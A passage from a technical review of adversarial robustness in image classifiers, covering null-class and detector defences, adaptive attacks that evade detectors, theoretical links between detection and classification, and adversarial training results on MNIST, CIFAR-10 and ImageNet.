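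This works in three dimensions because the noise reaches every part of the cube. The roughly 15,000 noise images are enough to place one about every 0.04 along each axis, and each has about a 1 in 250 chance of coming within 0.1 of a given ramp in every pixel. But an MNIST digit has 784 values, mostly near 0 or 1. The chance of a noise image coming that close to the digit is about 1 in 10 for each value, and so about 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ for the whole picture.

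In 784 dimensions, noise images are also far from every digit. The squared difference between a black or white pixel and a random value averages 1/3, so the distance from a digit to a noise image is about √(784/3), or 16, and almost never below 14. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.2 moves the digit by only 0.2 × √784, or 5.6. A network can therefore learn to separate digits from noise perfectly while the borders between digit classes stay where they were, close to real digits.

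### Null examples for handwritten digits

Roos expected uniform noise to cover the space of digits only thinly, and so added two kinds of null example that are more like digits. A mixed image is the average of two digits from different classes. A shuffled image is a digit cut into square tiles, between 1 and 14 pixels wide, and reassembled in random order. Roos trained networks on digits together with each of the seven combinations of noise, mixed and shuffled images, and compared them with a baseline network trained only on digits. Null examples made up half the training set for the null-trained networks. Over 30 repetitions, all the networks labelled about 99% of clean test digits correctly, though the null-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the baseline.

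To make adversarial images, Roos computed the gradient sign on the baseline network for 1,000 digits and found the smallest ε at which the baseline made an error. That value was most often around 0.2, and it was below 0.4 for more than 80% of the images. Roos then ran the null-trained networks on these images and on others with ε from 0 to 1.

Training on uniform noise alone helped only slightly, as expected from the distances above. Training on mixed images prevented nearly all wrong digit labels up to an ε of about 0.6, and training on shuffled images did so from about 0.5 upwards. Networks trained on both kinds of image gave almost no wrong digit labels at any ε.

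According to Roos, mixed images work because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which puts the digits near the corners of pixel space. The gradient-sign attack makes pixels greyer, which moves a digit away from its corner. The average of two digits is grey wherever they differ, so the mixed images lie between the corners, and the network learns to label that region "null". Colour photographs are not confined to corners, and Roos leaves them and stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent, to future work.

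The experiment's main weakness is that Roos computed every attack against the baseline and none against the null-trained networks. An attacker who knew about the null class would follow the null-trained network's gradient towards a wrong digit and away from "null". The near-perfect result at ε = 1 shows that the attacks were far from the worst case. With ε = 1, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, for example a 3 into a clean test picture of a 7, which the network should label "7", so no accurate classifier can withstand every change of that size.

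An earlier proposal has the same gap. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained a null class on adversarial images. They trained the network to give "null" a higher probability the more pixels had been changed. The network usually kept the original label after small changes and rejected images with large ones. They tested it only with attacks computed on a substitute network. None of these attacks succeeded on MNIST, and fewer than 10% succeeded on German traffic signs, where moderate changes caused the errors.

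### A bus that disappears

Even if a null class caught every altered picture, the classifier would still fail to recognize a slightly altered bus as a bus. Roos's best networks labelled nearly all digits "null" once ε exceeded 0.1, although people can easily read most of them. An attacker who cannot get a car's classifier to label a bus "ostrich" could still get it to label the bus "null".

The usual way of scoring these defences hides the problem because it counts a rejected image as a failed attack. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes this convention, under which an attack on a classifier with a null class succeeds only if the output is wrong and is not "null".

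Refusing to classify an input is useful when there is a fallback. Hosseini and colleagues note that a rejected medical sample gets an additional test, and that a self-driving car can hand control to a human driver. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a classifier that handles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to a person. Refusal is less useful if the attacker wants to stop the system or overwhelm the people who handle rejected inputs.

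*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) measured this drawback for CCAT, an earlier method that rejects pictures on which a specially trained network has low confidence. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. Its robust accuracy was 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4, counting every rejection of an altered digit as a success. But changes of at most 0.02 were enough to make it reject 99.3% of the digits.

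Chen and colleagues therefore propose counting each rejection as a loss, which is largest for an unaltered picture and shrinks as the perturbation grows. Their training method, CPR, reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods.

### Adaptive attacks on ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, ran the test missing from Roos's experiment. They examined ten detectors from seven papers, including one by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues that adds an extra class to the network. They attacked an ordinary network on every training picture, put the resulting images in the extra class and trained a new network on the enlarged set.

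On MNIST, the new network put 98.5% of fresh adversarial images in the extra class when the attack targeted the original network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean length of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the extra class was ineffective even against an attacker unaware of it, because catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean pictures.

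Other detectors are separate from the classifier, and the attack must get past both. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into one function with an extra class. Let Z₁ to Z_N be the classifier's scores, and let D be a detector output that is positive for pictures the detector flags. The score of the extra class is

(D + 1) × max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

When the largest Z is positive, the extra class scores highest if D is positive, and a real class scores highest if D is negative. An ordinary attack that makes the combined function return a wrong real class therefore both fools the classifier and evades the detector. Attacks on some detectors required a different objective. The table shows how much larger the changes had to be.

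| What the detector uses | Pictures | Average change without detector | Average change that evades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the picture | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of activity in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
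| Disagreement between runs with random units switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

People may begin to notice changes as large as the last two. On CIFAR-10, switching off random units worked better than any other detector and made the necessary change about five times as large, but the change was still invisible.

Two of these defences relied directly on the premise that adversarial images are unlike natural ones. One measured how much a picture varies in the directions where the training pictures vary least. It worked on MNIST because attacks alter pixels at the border of the picture, which are almost always black in real digits. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between adversarial and natural images on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they evaded the detector by altering pictures only in directions of high variance. The other defence looked for pictures with low density in the network's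 last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original 80% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones. This is compatible with the evidence that ordinary attacks move images off the data manifold. Ordinary attacks are not constrained to stay near the manifold, but an attacker who knows that a detector checks for distance from it can search for a change that passes the check.

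### Turning a detector into a classifier

Many researchers assumed that detecting an altered picture must be much easier than labelling it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Let D be a classifier with a reject option. D is robust on a clean picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. From D, Tramèr constructs a classifier C that never rejects. Given a picture z, which an attacker may have altered, C works as follows:

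1. If D gives z a label, C returns that label.
2. If D rejects z, C searches all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that D accepts, and returns the label D gives it.
3. If D rejects all of them, C guesses.

Suppose that D is robust on x at distance ε and that z is within ε/2 of x. The proof that C labels z correctly has three steps:

1. If D gives z a label, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x.
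2. If D rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and D accepts x.
3. Any picture w that the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, w is within ε of x. Since D accepts w, it must give w the correct label, and C returns it.

C is therefore robust at ε/2 on every picture where D is robust at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

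The classifier C may be extremely slow, because searching all pictures within ε/2 is intractable for a deep network. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector D used. Tramèr considers this important because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. If so, a claim that a detector is robust at ε deserves as much scepticism as a claim that a classifier is robust at ε/2.

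For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% when Tramèr made the comparison. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One had a reported robust accuracy of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean length of 2.9, whereas the best classifier had 30% at half that length. Most of these results came from tests with attacks that did not take the detector into account, and stronger attacks had already broken several of the detectors.

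The theorem does not disprove any of these claims, because a very slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. Certified results are easier to compare fairly, since they do not depend on the strength of an attack. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for perturbations up to 4/255, and a detector had 37% for perturbations up to 8/255. At twice those perturbation sizes, the figures were 33% and 32%.

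Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe how that detector learns. For each attacked picture, part of the training objective takes the smaller of two losses, one for the correct label and one for the reject class, so either answer is acceptable. They replaced the single reject class with several and raised certified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST. They had to add a term to the objective because the network otherwise used only a few of the reject classes.

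### What rejection adds to a robust classifier

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier assigns a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x to a picture z at most ε away and the detector accepts z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both. It has the correct label because the classifier is robust around x, and it has the same label as z because the detector accepted z, so z's label is correct.

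This detector may reject a picture after the slightest change. Chen and colleagues generalise the construction by narrowing the zone of rejection along the classifier's borders. Suppose that a classifier labels a bus correctly after any change up to 6/255, and that a new version rejects every picture within 2/255 of a border. The new version is sure to label the bus correctly only after changes up to 4/255, but it either labels the bus correctly or rejects it after any change up to 8/255. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some data, no classifier can improve on their construction's bound.

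### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

The results so far limit how much an attacker may change a picture. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow the attacker to submit anything at all and still guarantee few errors, under these assumptions:

- There are two labels, and the correct labelling rule f belongs to a known class of rules with VC dimension d. This is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line, it is 2.
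- The rule f is the same for training and test inputs.
- The learner has n labelled training examples and receives all n test inputs together, without labels, before it decides which to reject.

The attacker may know the training examples, the trained classifier h and the algorithm, Rejectron, and may replace any number of test inputs. Rejectron looks for another classifier from the same class as h that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats this until no such classifier disagrees with h on accepted inputs that make up more than a share ε of all test inputs.

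The correct rule f agrees with h on the training examples, because h fits them perfectly. If h mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the test inputs without rejecting them, f would be the kind of rule Rejectron searches for, so the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also rejects few normal inputs, because it never rejects a training example and normal test inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

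Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs that the classifier mislabels and the share of normal inputs that it rejects are each at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For intervals on a line and a million examples, this is about 0.9%. They also prove that, for some classes of rules, no algorithm can make the sum of the two shares shrink faster than √(d/n).

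The learner needs the test inputs in advance because an attacker could otherwise find one input that h gets wrong and submit it over and over. In a batch, the learner can detect the copies as a group on which another plausible rule disagrees with h. Because it needs a batch, the method suits a daily review of uploaded pictures better than a car that must react immediately.

The guarantee is of little use for large image classifiers. Their VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training pictures, so the bound is above 100%. The guarantee also limits rejections only for inputs the attacker has not altered, so the algorithm may reject every altered picture. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which builds on this work, acknowledges that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations but may at least abstain on perturbed inputs.

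Abstention seems better suited to unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of their algorithm rejected mostly capitals.

*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can move a picture's internal representation any distance, but only in a randomly chosen set of directions. The paper reports that a classifier that must always answer is provably vulnerable to this attacker, while one that abstains when no training example is close enough can resist. In experiments, requiring a closer match prevented more errors but made the classifier abstain more often.

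### Reject options in 2025 and 2026

Theorists still study abstention under attack. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies how to limit abstentions while allowing no errors on a sequence of inputs chosen by an attacker. Researchers also continue to build new detectors, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that these have to recognise attacks they were not trained on.

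Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested how well adversarially trained classifiers work with a reject option. Such a classifier rejects a picture when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and its coverage is the share of pictures it accepts. Rejection helps under attack only if the classifier is more uncertain about the pictures it mislabels than about those it labels correctly.

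They found that higher robust accuracy did not ensure this. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, they used AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, labelled 52.9% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 51.6% for a network trained with standard adversarial training. But the share of pictures that it both accepted and mislabelled, averaged over all levels of coverage, was also higher, at 12.8% compared with 12.3%. To keep the risk of error at 5% under attack, three of the strongest earlier methods could accept only 26%, 23% and 18% of pictures.

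Sournac and colleagues propose a method, EV-AT, that trains the uncertainty as well as the label. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_c, zero or more, for each class c, and the probability of the class is

p_c = (e_c + 1) / S

where S is the sum of e_c + 1 over all classes. With ten classes and no evidence for any, each has a probability of 10%, and the classifier can reject the picture because the probabilities are evenly spread. With evidence of 90 for "truck" and none for the others, the probability of "truck" is 91%. During training, the program searches for the change to each picture that most alters the logarithms of e_c + 1, then adjusts the network to reduce that effect.

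In the same comparison, EV-AT labelled 55.4% of attacked pictures correctly and lowered the average share of accepted errors to 10.7%. It also had the highest clean accuracy, at 88.2%. These figures may overstate how well its reject option resists attack, because AutoAttack tries only to change the label. An attacker who knew about the reject option would also try to lower the uncertainty, as Carlini and Wagner did with earlier detectors.

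## Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training applies the common reply most directly, by adding the missing adversarial images to the training data. Training sets often include altered copies of pictures, such as shifted ones, because a classifier is likely to receive similar pictures in use. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial images, by contrast, rarely occur naturally and are useful in training because they expose the network's current errors.

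### From a stored pool to one step per picture

Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images from MNIST in 2013. They kept a pool of these images, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training set. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for networks of that size trained with a penalty on large weights and about 1.3% for those trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The method helped only when they kept a separate pool for each layer, altering that layer's output and training the later layers on the result. Altering the outputs of higher layers seemed more useful than altering the input images.

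Those figures measure errors on ordinary digits, not robustness. The method was also slow. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with the gradient-sign step. Their loss gives equal weight to a picture and its altered version:

½ · J(x, y) + ½ · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)), y)

With ε at 0.25, adversarial training lowered a maxout network's test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on altered digits held out from training to decide when to stop. The test error fell to an average of 0.78% over five runs. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%.

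The adversarially trained network still mislabelled 17.9% of gradient-sign images, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Shalizi worries that training on adversarial images only moves them elsewhere. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' results gives this worry some support. Images computed on the original network fooled the new network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images computed on the new network itself, although an attacker who knows a network's gradient should do better than one who has to use another network's. The new network's gradient had probably become a poor guide to its errors, so a single step based on it no longer reached some of them.

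### What worst-case training does to the weights

For a linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1, the effect of the worst attack on training has an exact formula. Let s = y(w·x + b) be the score in favour of the correct label y. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). The gradient-sign attack lowers s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises the average of

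log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − s))

Large weights raise this loss, as they do under an ordinary weight penalty. But the effect fades once s is much larger than ε‖w‖₁, whereas an ordinary penalty applies however well the classifier does. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference mattered in practice. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a penalty on the absolute values of the first layer's weights was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, and the network's training error stayed above 5%.

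In the example with shape and a texture spread over 3,072 pixel values, noise training barely reduced the weight on texture, but worst-case training removes it. Suppose an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.03. Dogs have an average texture of +0.01, which the attacker can lower to −0.02, on the cats' side of zero. Any positive weight on texture then makes attacked dogs look more like cats, and a negative weight would be even worse, so the best weight is zero.

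The original classifier mislabels 0.23% of clean pictures and about 93% of attacked ones. The classifier that uses only shape mislabels 2.3% of clean pictures and 2.6% of attacked ones. It is far more robust, but it makes ten times as many errors on clean pictures because it does not use a measurement that helps tell dogs from cats.

### The min–max objective

Mądry and colleagues generalised this idea to deep networks, for which no formula gives the worst change. They defined the goal of training as

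min over weights θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any change that stays within the budget. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst altered version of a picture, and the outer minimum looks for weights that make this loss small on average. In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget.
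2. Run several steps of projected gradient descent against the current network.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the altered pictures, with their correct labels.
4. Change the weights a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the altered pictures.

With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. The network trains only on altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used an equal mix of clean and altered ones.

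The third step treats the altered pictures as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which picture is worst. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried attacks that let training account for this effect, but the results were weaker. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem to justify ignoring it. A small change in the weights moves the worst picture slightly, but because the loss is already at its maximum there, the move barely changes the loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a ReLU network's loss is not smooth, and gradient descent finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

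Noise training, by comparison, replaces the maximum over δ with an average over random δ, which can be small while the maximum is large.

### Why the inner attack must be strong

If the attack used in training misses the worst changes, the training loss can be low while the network is still easy to fool. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on gradient-sign images with a large budget had no robustness to projected gradient descent. The gradient-sign method takes a single step, which produces such a restricted set of images that a network can learn to handle only those. With a small budget, the loss is often nearly linear around a picture, so one step finds almost the same image as many steps do.

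*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained on gradient-sign images. At the end of training, the network correctly labelled 94% of test images altered by the same attack but 75% of clean ones. Against stronger attacks, its accuracy fell from just over 40% at the best point in training to less than 2% at the end. A network can do better on altered images than on clean ones because the attack uses the correct label to compute the change, which can then reveal the label. Researchers call this label leaking.

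One-step training is still attractive because it takes much less computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies how to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a failure of one-step training in which clean accuracy stays high while robust accuracy falls to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 12/255, two fast training methods produced networks with clean accuracies of 80% and 62% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Two others avoided the collapse and reached robust accuracies of 30% and 32%.

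The network must also be large enough. A straight line may be enough to separate two sets of points, but a boundary that also stays outside a box around every point can be much more complicated. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained against the strong attack learned to give every picture the same label, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Larger networks reached a lower loss on attacked pictures.

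### Whether the adversarial images only moved

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3 and 40 attack steps. The network labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 93.2% under one run of the 40-step attack. Accuracy was 89.3% when they used 100 steps and took the worst result of 20 random starts.

For CIFAR-10, the network was trained on images in which an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, using seven steps of size 2. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. The table shows the adversarially trained network's accuracy on attacked images, in per cent.

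| How the attacker made the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 steps on an ordinary network of the same design | 86.0 |
| 7 steps on a separately trained copy of the robust network | 64.2 |
| One step on the robust network itself | 56.1 |
| 7 steps on the robust network itself | 50.0 |
| 20 steps on the robust network itself | 45.8 |

A new search on the robust network found adversarial images near only about half of the pictures. If training had only moved the adversarial images, as Shalizi worried, the search would have found one near almost every picture. Images made for an ordinary network hardly affected the robust one, but that would also be true if training had only moved them. Unlike in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who knew the robust network's gradient did better than one who used a copy, so the gradient still worked well for finding errors.

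Most of this gain has remained under stronger attacks developed since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 44.0%, compared with 0% for a network with ordinary training.

In the notebook *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018, last updated in 2025), Shalizi accepts that Ilyas and colleagues identified fragile patterns that help to classify normal pictures. He is less convinced that the networks they trained without those patterns can resist new attacks. Tests with existing attacks cannot settle this, because they usually give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

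### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust networks from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, MeanSparse, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal activity.

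MeanSparse's added operation appears to have weakened the attack more than it strengthened the network. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy under any known attack. For MeanSparse this is 73.10%, from an attack that used an approximate gradient for the added operation. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues scores 73.71% without the operation, so it ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench similarly lowers MeanSparse's score from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.66% of the network that MeanSparse modifies.

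A newer network does better than any of these. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
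| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |

Much of the gain since 2017 comes from extra training images and computation. Even the best of these networks mislabels one image in four under attack, although most people would hardly notice changes of 8/255. Robust accuracy is lower on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, the transformer correctly labels 44.07% of images attacked with changes of up to 8/255. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's survey correctly labels 62.12%, but against changes only half as large (4/255).

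Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES, which separates the two aims of being correct and being stable. Its loss for a picture x with label y is

J(x, y) + β · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second measures the greatest disagreement D between the network's outputs for the clean picture and for any altered version within the budget. The constant β sets the weight of the second term. A higher β usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but for a smaller version of the transformer, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and left robust accuracy close to 71%.

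### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, so readers cannot see how much the training has reduced clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the 186 networks with ordinary ones in several ways. Comparison with the best ordinary accuracy on record shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust network, but an ordinary network of the same or a similar design is a better guide to the effect of the training itself. The table gives the average results, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

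| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to ordinary network of similar design | Gap to best ordinary network, ten most robust only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
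| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Robust networks lose much more clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks lose less clean accuracy than the average robust network, so a more robust network does not always have lower clean accuracy. Still, MeanSparse mislabels 6.4% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, more than ten times as many as the best ordinary network, which mislabels 0.5%.

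These gaps only roughly estimate how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. For 94 of the networks, Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for the exact design and used a related one, often a smaller network. With exact matches only, the average gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. The ordinary accuracies also come from different papers with different training methods. Many of the robust networks trained on extra or computer-generated pictures that their ordinary counterparts did not have, so the gaps probably understate the drop.

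The averages also include unusual cases. According to RobustBench, four of the 98 networks on the main CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. The largest gap, 54.8 points, is for a small network designed to be provably robust.

The smallest gap on that list is 4.3 points, for a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which Bunzel's survey does not include, is 3.7 points below the best ordinary network. The gap on CIFAR-10 has therefore kept shrinking but has not disappeared.

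### Changes of another size or kind

The main weakness of adversarial training is that networks become robust mostly to the kind and size of change they were trained on. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network was robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), the limit used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply for slightly larger changes. No classifier can be robust to changes of every size, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

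Rankings based on a single budget can therefore mislead. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend measuring the whole robustness curve

ρ(ε) = the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and whose nearest error is more than ε away

One network can be more robust than another to small changes to an image but less robust to large ones. When Scionis and colleagues used different limits on the size of the change from those in RobustBench, nearly every network changed rank. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change, 17 networks moved at least five places. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, all ten networks moved at least two places.

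To estimate the curves, they ran various attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each picture, and kept the smallest change any attack found. They then selected combinations of these attacks that come close to the same result with less computation. For changes limited per pixel value, their best combination matched or outperformed AutoAttack on 10 of 13 networks. The figures on RobustBench may therefore still be somewhat too high for some networks.

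Changes can also differ in kind. A limit of 8/255 on each value lets an attacker change the whole picture slightly, but not turn a black pixel white. A limit on the sum of all the changes lets an attacker change a few pixels completely. A network trained only under the first limit has not been trained on such concentrated changes, and Scionis and colleagues note that standard benchmarks do not test robustness to them.

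Training can cover several kinds of change at once, but this seems to reduce clean accuracy further. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) evaluates two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The one trained on changes limited by their absolute sum labels 87.1% of clean test images correctly. The other, trained on changes limited by absolute sum, by Euclidean length and by largest single value, labels 81.7% correctly. Their training methods also differ, so the extra kinds of change may not account for the whole difference.

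Adversarial training also leaves networks vulnerable to fooling images, because the training objective does not reward a network for rejecting static. Sehwag and colleagues showed this vulnerability by attacking adversarially trained networks.

### Training on and off the manifold

Adversarial training on pixels mostly uses off-manifold images. Stutz and colleagues had instead trained with on-manifold images, which improved accuracy on new pictures. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of training on more varied photographs and then combined them.

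To get images with a known manifold, "Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness" trained StyleGAN, a network that generates a picture g(w) from a code w, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. It then searched for the code whose picture looked most like each photograph, and replaced the photograph with that picture. Every picture in the resulting dataset therefore lies exactly on the generator's manifold, which is the set of pictures it can generate. An on-manifold attack adds a small change λ to the code and generates a new picture, which may show an object with a slightly different shape or texture. An ordinary attack adds a change δ to the pixels.

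Their combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, minimises the sum of the two worst-case losses:

max over δ of J(g(w) + δ, y) + max over λ of J(g(w + λ), y)

Each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, and each value in the code by up to 0.02. The test attacks took 50 steps, ten times as many as those used in training. Lin and colleagues also tested attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Some added fog or snow to the picture or distorted it through JPEG compression, and others changed pixels under a limit on the Euclidean length of the total change. The table shows the percentage of pictures each network labelled correctly.

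| Test | Ordinary training | Pixel changes | On-manifold changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 74.7 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 78.0 |
| Pixel attack, 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 0.3 | 37.9 |
| On-manifold attack | 0.3 | 7.2 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| Fog | 0.0 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 46.4 | 28.4 | 51.2 |
| JPEG compression | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 14.3 |
| Limited Euclidean length | 1.7 | 42.0 | 5.9 | 51.4 |

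Each kind of training protected well only against its own kind of attack. On-manifold training gave the network almost no protection against pixel changes, as one would expect if most ordinary adversarial images lie off the manifold. The combined method kept nearly all the robustness to pixel changes and did better than either kind of training alone on all four attacks that were not used in training.

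The combined network also had higher clean accuracy than an ordinarily trained network. On-manifold changes produce plausible new pictures of the same object, so training on them works like having more data. The network may still have lost useful patterns by training on pixel changes, as in the shape-and-texture example, but it gained more accuracy than it lost.

The results also held for the original photographs, which the generator cannot reproduce exactly. The combined method was more accurate than pixel training on clean photographs (74.7% compared with 71.1%) and under the fog attack (36.3% compared with 23.3%), but slightly less accurate under the pixel attack (34.6% compared with 37.3%). Lin and colleagues also added on-manifold changes to TRADES, which raised accuracy under the on-manifold attack from 8.9% to 26.8% and lowered it under the pixel attack from 46.1% to 42.6%. Accuracy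 under the snow attack fell by 1 point, so training on both kinds of change does not help against every new attack.

The experiment used only ten classes and did not use AutoAttack. The method also depends on a generator that covers the natural variation within each class, and an attacker can look for changes that the generator cannot produce. Even the combined network mislabelled about two thirds of the foggy pictures and six in seven of those attacked through JPEG compression.

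A developer can keep training the network as new attacks appear, instead of trying to anticipate every kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes recent proposals for doing this, called continual adaptive robustness. Under these proposals, the network will be vulnerable to a new kind of attack at first, and the developer aims to adapt it once the attack is known.

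## More data, more compute and longer training

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 to produce a network that labelled nearly all its training pictures correctly even under attack. On test pictures, its accuracy was 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. This drop in robustness on new pictures fits Shalizi's suggestion that the trouble lies in the gaps between training examples, and it is a reason to think more examples would help.

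### How many examples robustness needs

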